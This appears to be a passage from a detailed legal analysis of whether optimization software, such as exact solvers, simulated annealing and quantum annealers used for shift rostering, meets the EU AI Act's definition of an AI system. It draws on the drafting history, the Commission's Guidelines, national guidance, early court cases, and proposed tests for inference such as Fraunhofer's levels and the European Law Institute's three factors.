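Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, was the first of these texts to drop the word "optimization", yet it had one of the broadest definitions. It too deleted Annex I, but it followed the OECD's approach instead of narrowing the list. Its definition covered any machine-based system that is meant to work with more or less autonomy and can produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives. The article did not contain the verb "infers", which the OECD had not yet added to its own definition. All six versions of the roster tool, including R, would therefore satisfy the article if they have some autonomy. However, a recital said that AI differs from simpler software in its learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities, which could have excluded R.

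The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, a month after the OECD published its revised definition, and Article 3(1) follows that revision, including the word "infers". Recital 12 refers to alignment with international organizations, as Parliament's text did, and adopts the Council's two families of techniques and its exclusion of rules defined solely by natural persons. Methods in the second family draw their inferences from knowledge that someone has encoded or from a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved". The final text omits the earlier lists of examples.

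| Text | Where search and optimization appear | R | S, H and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Annex I, point (c) | Probably AI | AI |
| Council compromise, November 2021 | Annex I, point (c) | Probably not AI | Probably AI |
| Council position, December 2022 | Recitals 6a and 6b | Not AI | Probably AI |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Nowhere | AI under the article, doubtful under the recital | Probably AI |
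| Final Act, 2024 | Nowhere | Probably not AI | Disputed |

### Whether deletion means exclusion

A vendor who wants its solver to fall outside the Act can reasonably argue from this history that legislators meant to exclude it, and a court could agree. Legislators had a draft that named search and optimization twice, but adopted a text that mentions neither. They had also said since 2021 that they wanted to keep traditional software out, and a solver based on methods from the 1960s fits that description.

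By the same argument, the Act would exclude deep learning, which nobody believes. Recital 12 doesn't name neural networks, deep learning or expert systems either, although the Council's 2022 recitals named all three. The negotiators removed every example, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the Act excludes that technique. They also had other reasons to drop the lists. Governments had objected to an annex that the Commission could rewrite, and Parliament preferred a definition close to the OECD's, which has no list.

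What remains in the text is somewhat favorable to inclusion. "Logic- and knowledge-based approaches" is still one of the two families, and when the Council last spelled out what it meant by this term, it included search and optimization. An integer program is also a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved" in the ordinary sense of those words. And Article 10 of the final Act still has a provision for high-risk systems that don't involve training a model, so AI in the Act can't mean machine learning alone. (Expert systems would be enough to explain that provision, however, so it doesn't show that solvers count.)

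The deletion of optimization from the text is not enough to conclude that solvers are excluded, but the drafting history gives only modest support to the view that the legislators meant to include them. The 2022 recitals were one institution's negotiating position, and Parliament never adopted them. Some negotiators may have accepted the final wording because it no longer mentioned optimization. The drafts don't give reasons for the changes, and EU courts give more weight to a law's wording, context and purpose than to its discarded drafts.

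Removing the annex also made it harder to settle whether exact solvers count as AI. Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission could have clarified their status, within limits, by amending the annex's list. The final Act lets it issue only non-binding guidelines on the definition. It did so in 2025, reusing parts of the Council's Recital 6b.

### The 2026 amendment

In 2026 the EU amended the Act, mainly to give companies and authorities more time. The duties for listed high-risk uses, including those in employment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Sources disagree about when the amending regulation was adopted, perhaps because Parliament and the Council vote separately and publication follows later, but the new application dates are fixed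 and don't depend on the adoption date.

The Commission's proposal for the amendment, published in November 2025, added definitions of smaller companies to Article 3 but left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged. It did not settle whether solvers meet that definition. A proposal can change before adoption, so the amended Act is the source to use for the exact wording. A vendor whose solver assigns shifts based on workers' behavior has until December 2027 to work out whether the high-risk duties apply.

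## What the EU definition and the Commission's guidelines say about each kind of tool

Article 3(1) of the final AI Act lists no techniques, so whether the Act covers a solver depends on the article's general wording, read together with Recital 12. The European Commission's Guidelines explain that wording in 64 paragraphs. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can settle what the Act means. The Guidelines discuss optimization less directly than many summaries suggest. They never use the words "solver", "integer programming", "annealing" or "genetic algorithm", so a vendor has to classify its tool by comparing it with the examples they give.

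### Six elements that cause little trouble

Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD's 2023 definition. It covers a machine-based system that has some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs that can influence an environment. The Commission counts seven elements in this definition, and a solver easily meets six of them.

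Any program on a computer is machine-based. Paragraph 13 extends the term to quantum and biological computers, so the quantum annealer (Q) qualifies too. *Handreiking inventarisatie, identificatie en classificatie AI-systemen* (Van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the Dutch central government, gives a decision tree worked through by hand as an example of what the element excludes. A ward manager who applied the cheapest-first rule with a pencil would therefore be outside the Act, whatever the status of the same rule in software (R).

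Autonomy requires only "some degree of independence". Under paragraph 18, a program is autonomous enough if a person types in the input and the program generates an output that nobody "explicitly and exactly specified". The exact solver, S, passes because it takes nine costs from the employer and returns a roster that nobody wrote down in advance. R also passes, and so does almost everything else. Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, a law firm's commentary, objects that most computer programs run automatically once someone has written them.

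Van Ham and colleagues phrase the autonomy test slightly more strictly, requiring the output to depend to some extent on factors the user can't influence. Simulated annealing (H) clearly meets this test because it draws random numbers. S is a slightly less clear case because the employer's nine costs alone determine the best roster, although the employer has no say in how the solver searches for it.

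The word "may" in the EU definition makes adaptiveness optional. Adaptiveness would also be a poor way to separate AI from optimization. *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that many deep learning models are frozen once they go into use, while some optimization algorithms keep refining their parameters.

The Commission's example of an objective in paragraph 24 is "the optimisation of some cost function", which S does with the total cost of a roster. This doesn't prove that S is AI. *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), a paper for European data protection officers, calls an objective essential but insufficient to distinguish AI from other algorithms. R also has an objective, though only an implicit one.

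The last two easy elements are the output and its influence, which work as they do in the OECD definition. The roster is a recommendation or a decision, and C turns up for the night shift because of it.

### Inference while building and while running

The remaining element is the capacity to infer, which the Commission calls "a key, indispensable condition" in paragraph 26. It adds that its understanding of inference doesn't contradict ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. The standard defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", where a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data.

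S clearly infers in this sense. The costs are its facts and the constraints are its rules. From these, branch and bound deduces that every roster with A on the early shift costs at least 17 and that a roster costing 15 exists, and so that A doesn't work early in the best roster.

Paragraph 29 gives less support for including S. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, whereas the OECD says it "also" refers to that phase. N, the model trained end to end, fits the Commission's reading, but S derives nothing until someone runs it.

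A strict reading of paragraph 29 would exclude S. But like the narrow reading of the OECD definition, it would also exclude expert systems, which the Commission classifies as AI in paragraph 39. The Commission also accepts in paragraph 10 that an element of the definition may be present in only one phase. Inference at run time is therefore probably enough, though a vendor could use the guidelines' wording to argue otherwise.

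### Search and optimization on both sides of the line

The Commission then sorts techniques into those that enable inference and systems that fall outside the definition. Optimization appears in both groups.

| Paragraphs | What they describe | Status in the Guidelines | Versions they could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 to 38 | Machine learning | AI technique | N |
| 39 | Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including "search and optimisation methods" | AI technique | S, H, Q, perhaps R |
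| 42 | Systems that improve optimization, or accelerate and approximate established methods | Outside | H, perhaps S and Q |
| 46 | Basic data processing under "fixed human-programmed rules" | Outside | R |
| 48 | Classical heuristics | Among the systems that may be outside | R, H, perhaps Q |

Paragraph 39 takes its wording largely from Recital 6b of the Council's 2022 text, including the reference to search and optimization that the final Act dropped. It names "sorting, searching, matching, chaining" as reasoning operations. The Commission doesn't limit "search and optimisation methods" to particular kinds.

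Paragraph 48 covers "classical heuristics", which find approximate solutions where an exact one would take too much time or too many resources. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm. Such a program looks several moves ahead, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. It can rarely search to the end of the game, so it uses a formula called an evaluation function to estimate how good each position is where the search stops.

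Minimax is plainly a search method, so the Commission's example of a system outside the definition uses a technique that paragraph 39 places inside it. The OECD's chess example, Deep Blue, illustrates the opposite point. The Commission explains that classical heuristics involve rules or trial and error "rather than data-driven learning". According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article on a law-firm blog, there is no reason why that should be decisive, since the approaches in paragraph 39 are also based on rules.

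The two lists can be partly reconciled if paragraph 39 names techniques that generally count as AI and paragraphs 41 to 51 exclude systems that use them in a very simple way. Paragraph 41 supports this reading, because it concerns systems that "infer in a narrow manner" and have only a limited capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their output. But this reading requires a measure of simplicity, and the examples don't provide one. Paragraph 39 lists sorting as a reasoning operation, while paragraph 46 lists it as basic data processing when a database does it. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis are a "prominent example" of AI in paragraph 39, yet paragraph 55 refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". A chess program that searches many moves ahead also isn't simple in any ordinary sense.

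Data Protection Report concludes that the Commission seems to exclude "basic" rules from the definition and include complex ones, whether or not people wrote them. Technology's Legal Edge criticizes this for defining AI by how complicated it appears. If complexity decides, a rostering tool could become AI because the employer hired more people, which would be a strange result. With three workers and three shifts, S has six possible rosters to consider. With twenty of each, the same code has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer checking a billion a second would need 77 years to go through them.

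### What paragraph 42 excludes

Vendors of solvers are most likely to cite paragraph 42. It excludes systems "used to improve mathematical optimisation" and systems that "accelerate and approximate traditional, well established optimisation methods". The Commission gives linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical techniques, as examples of such methods, and this choice has caused a separate dispute.

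The Commission goes on to describe systems that aid optimization, including machine-learning models that approximate part of an optimization problem and learned heuristics or search strategies that make a solver faster. S does the optimizing itself, so it doesn't improve or accelerate optimization in this sense. The Commission does not plainly state in paragraph 42 that a solver itself is outside the definition.

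Many summaries drop this distinction. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #23* lists basic mathematical optimization systems among those that the Commission "explicitly excludes". Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Provides Guidance on Scope of AI Systems* contrasts AI with simple systems that perform basic optimization, and Linklaters reads the paragraph as excluding systems used for "mathematical optimisation". The distinction is also missing from an engineering source, Ortgiese's *KI-basierte Lösungsbausteine im Verkehrsmanagement* (2025), a set of German Aerospace Center slides on traffic management. It gives mathematical optimization as an example of software outside the Act because it lacks the capacity to infer, but in paragraph 42 the Commission says that the excluded models do have that capacity. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) is closer to the text,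 referring to systems that improve, accelerate or approximate optimization.

The broader reading has some basis, though. The Commission suggests that a system may be basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". That description fits an integer-programming solver much better than it fits a newly trained model that speeds one up. It would also be odd for a learned add-on to fall outside the Act while the older program it assists falls inside.

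But the add-on only saves computing time, whereas the solver determines who works nights. The Commission relies on a similar distinction in paragraph 45, between improving a system's computational performance and changing how it makes decisions. If it had wanted to exclude solvers, it could simply have written "systems that perform mathematical optimization". Paragraph 42 is most naturally read as excluding add-ons but not solvers, though some of the reasons behind it would also apply to solvers.

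### The Commission's reasons and the objections to them

One of those reasons, in paragraph 41, is that the excluded systems have a limited capacity to "adjust autonomously their output". If this means learning after deployment, it conflicts with paragraph 23, under which a system does not need that ability. If it means that the output responds to new input, S does this well. If the cost of B's early shift rises from 3 to 6, the solver finds the new best roster without further instruction, moving B to the night shift and C to the early one, at a total cost of 17.

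Another reason is that the models in paragraph 42 can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organization, argues that this contradicts Recital 12, which says that an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL stresses that the word "or" makes any one of the three enough. A defender of the Commission could answer that the recital describes only the kind of inference that AI systems have, which leaves room for a weaker kind that doesn't count. That reading is possible, but neither Article 3(1) nor Recital 12 mentions narrow inference. ICCL's objection is strong for S, because people use S only to model the ward and reason about the model.

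ICCL also calls the reference to years of use "bizarre" and argues that how long people have used a system should be irrelevant. The Commission's own examples support this criticism, since paragraph 39 lists "early generation expert systems" as AI. Neural networks are not new either. Ortgiese's slides date the first mathematical model of artificial neurons to 1943, forty years before the paper on simulated annealing. Linklaters wonders whether the criterion comes from an old joke that defines AI as "anything computers still can't do", and says this is hardly a principled basis for drawing the line.

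Data Protection Report offers a more charitable explanation, that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. The Commission adds a footnote to the same sentence, saying that a transitional clause covers systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report explains that such systems come under the high-risk duties only after a substantial modification, unless a public authority uses them. The footnote predates the 2026 amendment, so the cut-off date that applies to vendors is the one in the amended Act. But the clause concerns high-risk AI systems already in use, so it makes age relevant to when the duties start, not to whether a system is AI.

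Linklaters has a more basic objection to excluding optimization: "many AI tools are inherently just solving optimisation problems". Training a neural network, for example, is an optimization problem. ICCL notes the same tension within the Guidelines, where paragraph 24 treats optimizing a cost function as an ordinary objective of an AI system and paragraph 42 excludes systems for improving optimization. The two paragraphs aren't strictly contradictory, since an objective is only one of the definition's seven elements. But a program can't fall outside the definition just because it optimizes.

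The Commission has good reason to limit the definition, since one that covered every program with a formula in it would bring in much of the world's software. But the practical effect would be smaller than it sounds, because the Commission says in paragraph 63 of its guidelines that the "vast majority" of AI systems have no duties under the Act. For a rostering tool, the definition matters mainly if the tool's use is on the high-risk list, and those are the cases in which workers have most to lose if the tool is excluded.

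Most of these criticisms date from the weeks after 6 February 2025, when the European Commission published the Guidelines as an approved draft, C(2025) 924. It formally adopted them on 29 July as C(2025) 5053, changing only the cover, the number and the legal status. The 64 paragraphs are the same in both versions, including misspellings such as "principes" and "anomality", so objections to the draft's treatment of optimization apply equally to the adopted text. The adopted text also exists in other official languages, for example in Slovak as the European Commission's *Usmernenie o vymedzení pojmu systém AI*. Burges Salmon, another law firm, reported in its summary of the draft that the Commission meant to update the Guidelines in light of practical experience.

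### The hand-written rule and the trained model

R, which repeatedly assigns the cheapest available pair, is one of the easier versions to classify. The best argument for including it in the definition is that it sorts and matches, two of the operations in paragraph 39, and that choosing the cheapest option is a simple form of optimization. In paragraph 47, the Commission excludes a sales dashboard partly because it "does not recommend how to improve sales", but that reason doesn't apply to R, which does recommend something.

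The case for exclusion is much stronger for R, which is almost certainly not an AI system. R fits two of the Commission's categories. It follows fixed instructions that a programmer wrote, which is basic data processing under paragraph 46. It is also a rule of thumb that quickly finds an acceptable answer, 18 instead of 15, which makes it a classical heuristic under paragraph 48. Recital 12 also supports exclusion, because it excludes rules that only people defined.

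N is almost certainly an AI system. It learned from past situations, each paired with the roster that someone chose, which is supervised learning as paragraph 33 describes it. Its objective is implicit in the training data, and freezing the model after training makes no difference. The best argument for exclusion comes from paragraph 49, which leaves out machine learning whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". A vendor could try this argument if N did no better than giving each worker the shift they have worked most often, but it would be weak for a model that balances the preferences of a whole ward.

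In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, treats an AI model as a component and not as an AI system on its own. This could matter to a developer who sells only the trained model. N becomes a system when someone embeds it in software that takes in the costs and outputs a roster.

### The exact solver

S is the hardest case and involves the most money, since commercial solvers do this kind of work in many industries.

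An integer program fits Recital 12's phrase "symbolic representation of the task to be solved", which favors counting S as AI. Paragraph 39 also lists search and optimization methods, and branch and bound is both. Neither of the obvious exclusions fits S well. Paragraph 42 covers aids to optimization, and paragraph 48 covers methods for finding approximate solutions, whereas S finds the best roster and proves that no other is better.

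The literal argument for excluding S is that people wrote every rule in it. As under the Council's 2022 text, the weakness of this argument is that it would also exclude expert systems. Data Protection Report describes this as a contradiction within Recital 12.

The chess program is a better argument. Minimax and branch and bound both search a tree of possibilities, using procedures that people wrote and no training data. If the chess program isn't AI because nobody trained it, it is hard to see why S should be. The chess program estimates while S proves, but that difference probably doesn't matter. Minimax also proves its result when the game is small enough to search to the end, as in tic-tac-toe. If exactness made the difference, a tic-tac-toe program could be AI while a strong chess program was not, which the Commission seems unlikely to have intended.

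S is probably an AI system, but the case is close. The Act carries more legal weight than the Guidelines, and Recital 12 fits S reasonably well. Within the Guidelines, the only paragraph that mentions search and optimization as a class puts them inside the definition, and no paragraph puts solvers outside it. An authority that gave more weight to the chess example and to the Commission's remarks about long-established methods could reach the opposite conclusion without misreading anything. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* argues, fairly in the case of solvers, that the Guidelines lack the practical "grip" organizations need to evaluate their situation with legal certainty.

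An employer's product may also not be a pure example of S. Data Protection Report expects that systems combining mathematical optimization with other techniques would rarely fall outside the definition, because they couldn't be called simple. Version L, in which a trained model predicts the costs, is therefore in a different position from S, and paragraphs 43 to 45 complicate that position further.

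### Simulated annealing

H solves the same problem as S from the same nine costs, but paragraph 48 describes H almost perfectly. H searches by trial and error, returns a good solution without proving that it is the best, and does not learn from data. Paragraph 42 also fits quite well, since H can be said to "approximate" what an exact method would find, and people have used it since the 1980s.

An argument for including H would again start from paragraph 39, adding that H's developers didn't define the rules that matter. They fixed the moves and the cooling schedule, but nothing in the code favors any worker or shift, and the path to the final roster depends partly on chance. One could also question whether H is a *classical* heuristic. The Commission describes those as "experience-based methods", which fits an experienced planner's rule of thumb better than a procedure borrowed from the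 physics of cooling solids. But the Guidelines define "classical" only by contrast with "modern machine learning systems", and H is certainly not one.

H is probably outside the definition under the Guidelines. Under the Act alone, treating H differently from S is hard to justify, because both infer a roster from the same representation of the task. A court that included S would probably also include H and disregard paragraph 48.

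Following the Guidelines closely would therefore have the odd effect of classifying the solver that proves its answer as AI, while excluding the random search that usually finds the same answer without proof. C works nights either way, but would have a better chance of legal protection if the employer had chosen the solver, which is the more reliable method.

### Whether quantum hardware changes the answer

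Paragraph 13 establishes only that a quantum annealer is a machine, which is the first element of the definition. A pocket calculator also meets that element, so meeting it isn't enough to make the annealer an AI system.

Otherwise Q resembles H. A developer could run simulated annealing on Q's penalty formula on a laptop, and the same setting would have the lowest score on both machines. If only one of the two runs counted as AI, the reason could not be what the program infers.

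A few arguments for inclusion are nevertheless slightly stronger for Q. The Commission treats many years of consolidated use as a sign of basic data processing, and quantum annealers don't have that history. Q also searches through a physical process rather than a list of instructions, so it is less natural to describe it as following rules that people defined. The Commission uses "classical" to contrast older methods with machine learning, so it would be a play on words to argue that a quantum annealer can't be a classical heuristic because physicists use "classical" to mean "not quantum".

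Paragraph 61 slightly supports these arguments because it makes classification depend on a system's "specific architecture and functionality". But Q has the same functionality as H, and its architecture affects its speed and reliability but doesn't change what it computes. Q is therefore more likely to be classified like H, which means it is probably outside the definition under the Guidelines but inside it if a court decides that search and optimization methods count in general.

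### National guidance and the first court cases

National authorities have mostly repeated the Commission's general criteria. A presentation by Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, lists Excel files, database systems and more "traditional" statistical models as outside the definition, which confirms that a tool like R is excluded. S is none of these, although an employer might run a solver inside a spreadsheet.

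The Dutch guide by van Ham and colleagues (August 2025 version) has a short decision tree that goes through the definition's elements one by one. It treats inference as the main difference between AI and other software, and its section on the definition doesn't mention solvers or optimization. The *GenAI compliance FAQ* from the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) likewise requires a system to learn, reason or model, and excludes systems that run only on rules set by people. S arguably fits both the requirement and the exclusion, since it reasons about rules set by people.

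An older guide from the Dutch economics ministry has more practical advice for such cases. *Gids AI-verordening* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2024) tells organizations to ask whether their system falls into one of the Act's risk categories before asking whether it is AI. If it falls into a category but isn't AI, the guide says they should still discuss whether it creates risks and whether meeting some of the Act's requirements would reduce them. Data Protection Report also recommends starting with the use. This order makes sense for a rostering tool, because an employer can usually tell whether its software allocates tasks on the basis of workers' behavior, even when it is legally unclear whether the software infers.

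None of this guidance can settle whether a tool counts as AI under the Act. The Bundesnetzagentur states that its information is non-binding and that only national courts and the CJEU can give binding interpretations of the Act.

The CJEU may not interpret the definition soon. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) knew of only two CJEU cases, as of May 2026, that invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both come from the same district court in Sofia and concern Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain decisions. One, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), is about a phone company's automated invoices. None of its 17 questions concerns the meaning of Article 3(1), even though software that only applies a tariff to a customer's usage would probably be basic data processing.

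The other case, a dispute between two insurers, comes closer. It involves software that simulates a road accident from data that an expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia court asks whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". Like S, such a program may calculate its result from figures and formulas that people supplied, and only an AI system can be a high-risk one. However, the CJEU could answer without deciding whether the program is an AI system. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, notes that the high-risk category in question covers tools for judicial authorities, and a court-appointed expert is not a judicial authority.

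## Proposed tests for how much inference makes a system AI

The AI Act sets no threshold for how much inference makes a system AI, which is a problem for lenders as well as vendors of rostering tools. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, and many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, which may or may not count as AI. Researchers have proposed several tests for such cases, which give the same answer for the hand-written rule (R) and the trained model (N), but not for the exact solver (S).

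### The Fraunhofer levels

The most technical test comes from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German applied research institute. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) grades a system by how far data shape the rule that turns its inputs into outputs.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because developers fix the whole mapping | Hard-coded rules |
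| 1 | The numbers in a formula of fixed form | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several predefined forms the system uses | Automated selection of variables |
| 3 | The structure of the mapping, either as explicit rules (3a) or implicitly (3b) | Decision trees (3a), nearest-neighbor methods (3b) |
| 4 | Also the features in which the system represents its input | Deep neural networks |

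Logistic regression is at level 1 because its developer chooses the formula before any training. For a loan applicant described by the numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the formula is

$$P(\text{default})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b)}},$$

and the data determine only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. More data could change how much income counts. They could not produce a rule such as "ignore income if the applicant has missed two payments" unless the developer had added a term for it. A decision tree could find that rule by itself.

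Poretschkin concludes that level 0 is certainly not AI and that systems at levels 3 and 4 can infer, but leaves levels 1 and 2 open. The VC dimension, which measures how many different mappings a method could learn, might have given a finer scale, but Poretschkin left it out because it can be hard to calculate.

### The dispute over logistic regression

Whether level 1 is enough for a system to count as AI remains open, mainly because paragraph 42 of the Guidelines names logistic regression while excluding certain aids to optimization. If the paragraph excludes regression models themselves, the threshold must be above level 1. Data Protection Report leans toward this reading, saying the Guidelines may exclude long-established statistical methods even when machine learning helps to apply them. During the Commission's consultation, according to Poretschkin, industry representatives repeatedly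 questioned whether logistic regression should count as AI.

ICCL argues that logistic regression meets the definition. Recital 12 describes AI systems as able to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", and fitting a regression's weights derives a model from data. Paragraph 42 is also a poor match for regression models because, as Poretschkin points out, they generally don't involve speeding up or approximating optimization methods.

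The European Commission probably intended to exclude regression, since it had little other reason to mention the method. But including regression fits the Act itself better. Until a court decides, a lender can defend either reading.

University of Halle students Müller and Kuqi (2025) suggest a compromise in their seminar paper, *Der EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They read paragraph 42 as excluding regression only in isolation, so using regression somewhere in face recognition software wouldn't exempt it from the Act. This is sensible, but it doesn't help much with credit scoring, where the score comes mostly from the regression. They also argue that regression isn't inference because it follows a strict mathematical procedure and gives the same result each time. That reasoning would also exclude S and many trained neural networks.

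### Two ways to build a scorecard

To show where inference can enter a system, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard awards points for facts such as income and past late payments, then adds them up. Both scorecards predicted whether a borrower would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. For both, Poretschkin left out age and number of dependents for ethical reasons, and used 70 percent of the data for training and the rest for testing.

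Before running a regression, scorecard developers usually sort each variable into bins, such as income bands. They then give each bin a "weight of evidence":

$$\text{WoE}=\ln\frac{\text{share of all non-defaulters who are in the bin}}{\text{share of all defaulters who are in the bin}}.$$

In one of Poretschkin's preliminary tables, the lowest income bin holds 13.1 percent of the non-defaulters and 17.6 percent of the defaulters, which gives it a weight of −0.30. In both workflows, each bin had to hold at least 5 percent of borrowers, and the weights had to rise or fall steadily from bin to bin, with a few exceptions.

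In the semi-automated workflow, a decision tree split each variable into bins that best separated defaulters from non-defaulters, measured by entropy, which is zero when a bin contains only one of the two groups. A program then added variables one at a time as long as each improved the model's average precision by at least 0.002. In the manual workflow, the researchers studied tables of default rates, set the bin boundaries themselves and kept the variables that passed a fixed cutoff for predictive value.

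| | Semi-automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | Decision tree (level 3a) | Researchers (level 0) |
| Choice of variables | Program (level 2) | Researchers, with a fixed cutoff |
| Weights | Logistic regression (level 1) | Logistic regression (level 1) |
| Overall level | 3a | 1 |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |
| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |

Average precision and AUROC both measure how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones, and 1 is a perfect score. The manual scorecard did only slightly worse, at least on this dataset, which is smaller than the ones lenders typically use.

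The workflow as a whole takes the level of its highest component. The final model is a logistic regression in both cases, so someone who examined only that model would put the semi-automated scorecard two levels too low. The decision tree isn't an AI system on its own either, because it produces bins rather than predictions or decisions. Poretschkin therefore argues that an assessment has to cover the whole workflow.

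Expert involvement can lower the level. In the semi-automated scorecard, two neighboring income bands both earned −3 points. If an expert merged them, the rest of the tree's structure would remain, so the binning would stay at level 3a. If the expert replaced only the income bands, the tree's other bins would keep the system at 3a. Poretschkin says that replacing all of the tree's boundaries would destroy the capability to infer, but by the paper's own rule, the system would still be at level 2 if a program chose the variables.

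Putting manual binning at level 0 is a problem because data shaped those bins too. The researchers studied default rates before setting the boundaries, and they set them to make the bins as predictive as possible. The level depends on whether a person or a program made the choice. If an analyst mechanically picked the best split each time, they would be doing the tree's job by hand, but the system would get a lower level.

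The two workflows even produced the same bins for the number of past late payments: none, one, and two or more. The semi-automated scorecard gave these 8, −13 and −28 points, and the manual one gave 8, −14 and −29. Every 20 points double the odds of avoiding default, so on either scorecard, having two or more late payments rather than none divides those odds by about 3.5. An applicant refused a loan because of late payments would find it hard to see why the Act should cover only one of the scorecards.

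### Where a solver lands on the scale

Poretschkin designed the framework for systems that learn, and a footnote excludes the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that Recital 12 also names. If applied to S anyway, it gives level 0, because S's mapping from cost tables to rosters is fixed. For any table, S returns a roster with the lowest total, regardless of past rosters. R is also at level 0, as are simulated annealing (H) and the quantum annealer (Q), since random draws and physical noise aren't data about workers or shifts.

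One could also argue for a higher level, because a roster is itself a mapping from workers to shifts. S uses the cost table to select one of six such mappings, which looks like level 2. With twenty workers, it might be level 3. Poretschkin makes a similar distinction for bins. If boundaries must be whole numbers between 0 and 100, there are 99 ways to place one boundary, 4,851 to place two, and about 5 × 10²⁸ to place fifty. Choosing among so many possibilities is closer to constructing a mapping than to selecting one from a list.

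Level 0 fits the framework better, because the framework concerns a mapping that the system keeps and applies to new inputs, and a roster is only the output for one week. Being at level 0 does not show that S is "certainly not AI", because the scale measures learning from data, and the best argument for including S is that it reasons from a symbolic representation of the task.

N is at level 4 if it is a deep neural network. The solver with learned cost predictions (L) is at the same level as its predictor, so a vendor who predicts costs with linear regression faces the same dispute as the lenders.

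### The European Law Institute's three factors

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent organization that works on the development of European law, proposed a test to the Commission in December 2024, two months before the Guidelines appeared. Solvers come closer to qualifying as AI under this test. The law professor Christiane Wendehorst and the AI researcher Bernhard Nessler drafted the proposal, according to *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024). They had already published the approach in a law journal in 2024, according to the University of Vienna's *Shaping AI Regulation* (2025).

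The test uses three factors, whose wording has changed. The earlier wording used here is from Wendehorst (2024), in *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU*, and the later wording is from the European Law Institute's account of its 2025 webinar.

| Factor | 2024 wording | 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The role of data or experience in creating and maintaining the system | The amount of data or domain-specific knowledge that went into development |
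| Operation | The degree of goal-directed optimization or search during use | The extent to which know-how arises during operation |
| Output | Discretion because the task is not formally determined | The degree of formal indeterminacy of outputs |

N scores high on development. S learns from no data, but its modeler has to know the ward's rules, and a real hospital has many more of them than the roster example. The 2025 wording counts such knowledge in favor of AI. *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)* (Groß, 2025), a law firm partner's explanation of the approach, instead contrasts training on large amounts of data with explicit rules, which would give S a low score. Yet the same firm's online questionnaire, *AI system classification tool* (Simpliant Legal), lists the encoding of expert rules as a sign of AI. Vendors and authorities will probably disagree about this feature too, since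 even one firm's publications treat it differently.

S, H and Q score high on operation under the 2024 wording because they search during use. N scores low if it only runs its input through a frozen network. The 2025 wording is less clear. S works out a roster that nobody knew beforehand, but it keeps nothing for the following week, so it creates "know-how" only in a loose sense. Wendehorst helped write both versions, so the later one probably expresses the same idea.

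Groß's examples make this factor harder to apply. A route planner that always computes the shortest route on a stored map scores low, while a navigation system that reacts to traffic jams scores high, even though both could use the same search algorithm. By analogy, S would score higher if the employer ran it again whenever someone called in sick, although the solver would be the same.

### Whether randomness should count

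S scores low on output because the cost table has exactly one best roster. H uses random numbers, so two runs on the same table could in principle give different rosters, one with C on the night shift at a total of 15 and the other with B at 17. If the test includes Groß's question of whether a system can give different outputs for the same input, H and Q score higher than S.

They shouldn't. Wendehorst's 2024 wording refers to discretion that arises because the *task* isn't formally determined, and all three tools have the same task. Anyone can add up the costs and see that 17 is worse than 15. A developer could also make H repeatable by fixing the starting value of its random number generator, and it would be strange if that made H less of an AI system. A chatbot set to give the same poem every time would still be doing a task with no single correct answer.

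Randomness can matter to workers, because C may find it harder to challenge a roster that the employer can't reproduce. That is a reason to require the employer to keep records, including the random numbers, but it doesn't show that H has more discretion than S.

S can have some discretion when rosters tie. If the cost of giving C the night shift rose from 9 to 11, two rosters would share the lowest total of 17, one with B on nights and the other with C. A detail of the solver's code would then decide who works nights. This would count under Simpliant Legal's questionnaire, which includes a question about "different but equally valid solutions". In most rosters, however, choosing the costs involves more discretion, and the employer does that before S runs. With N, nobody states the costs, so a high score is easier to justify for N.

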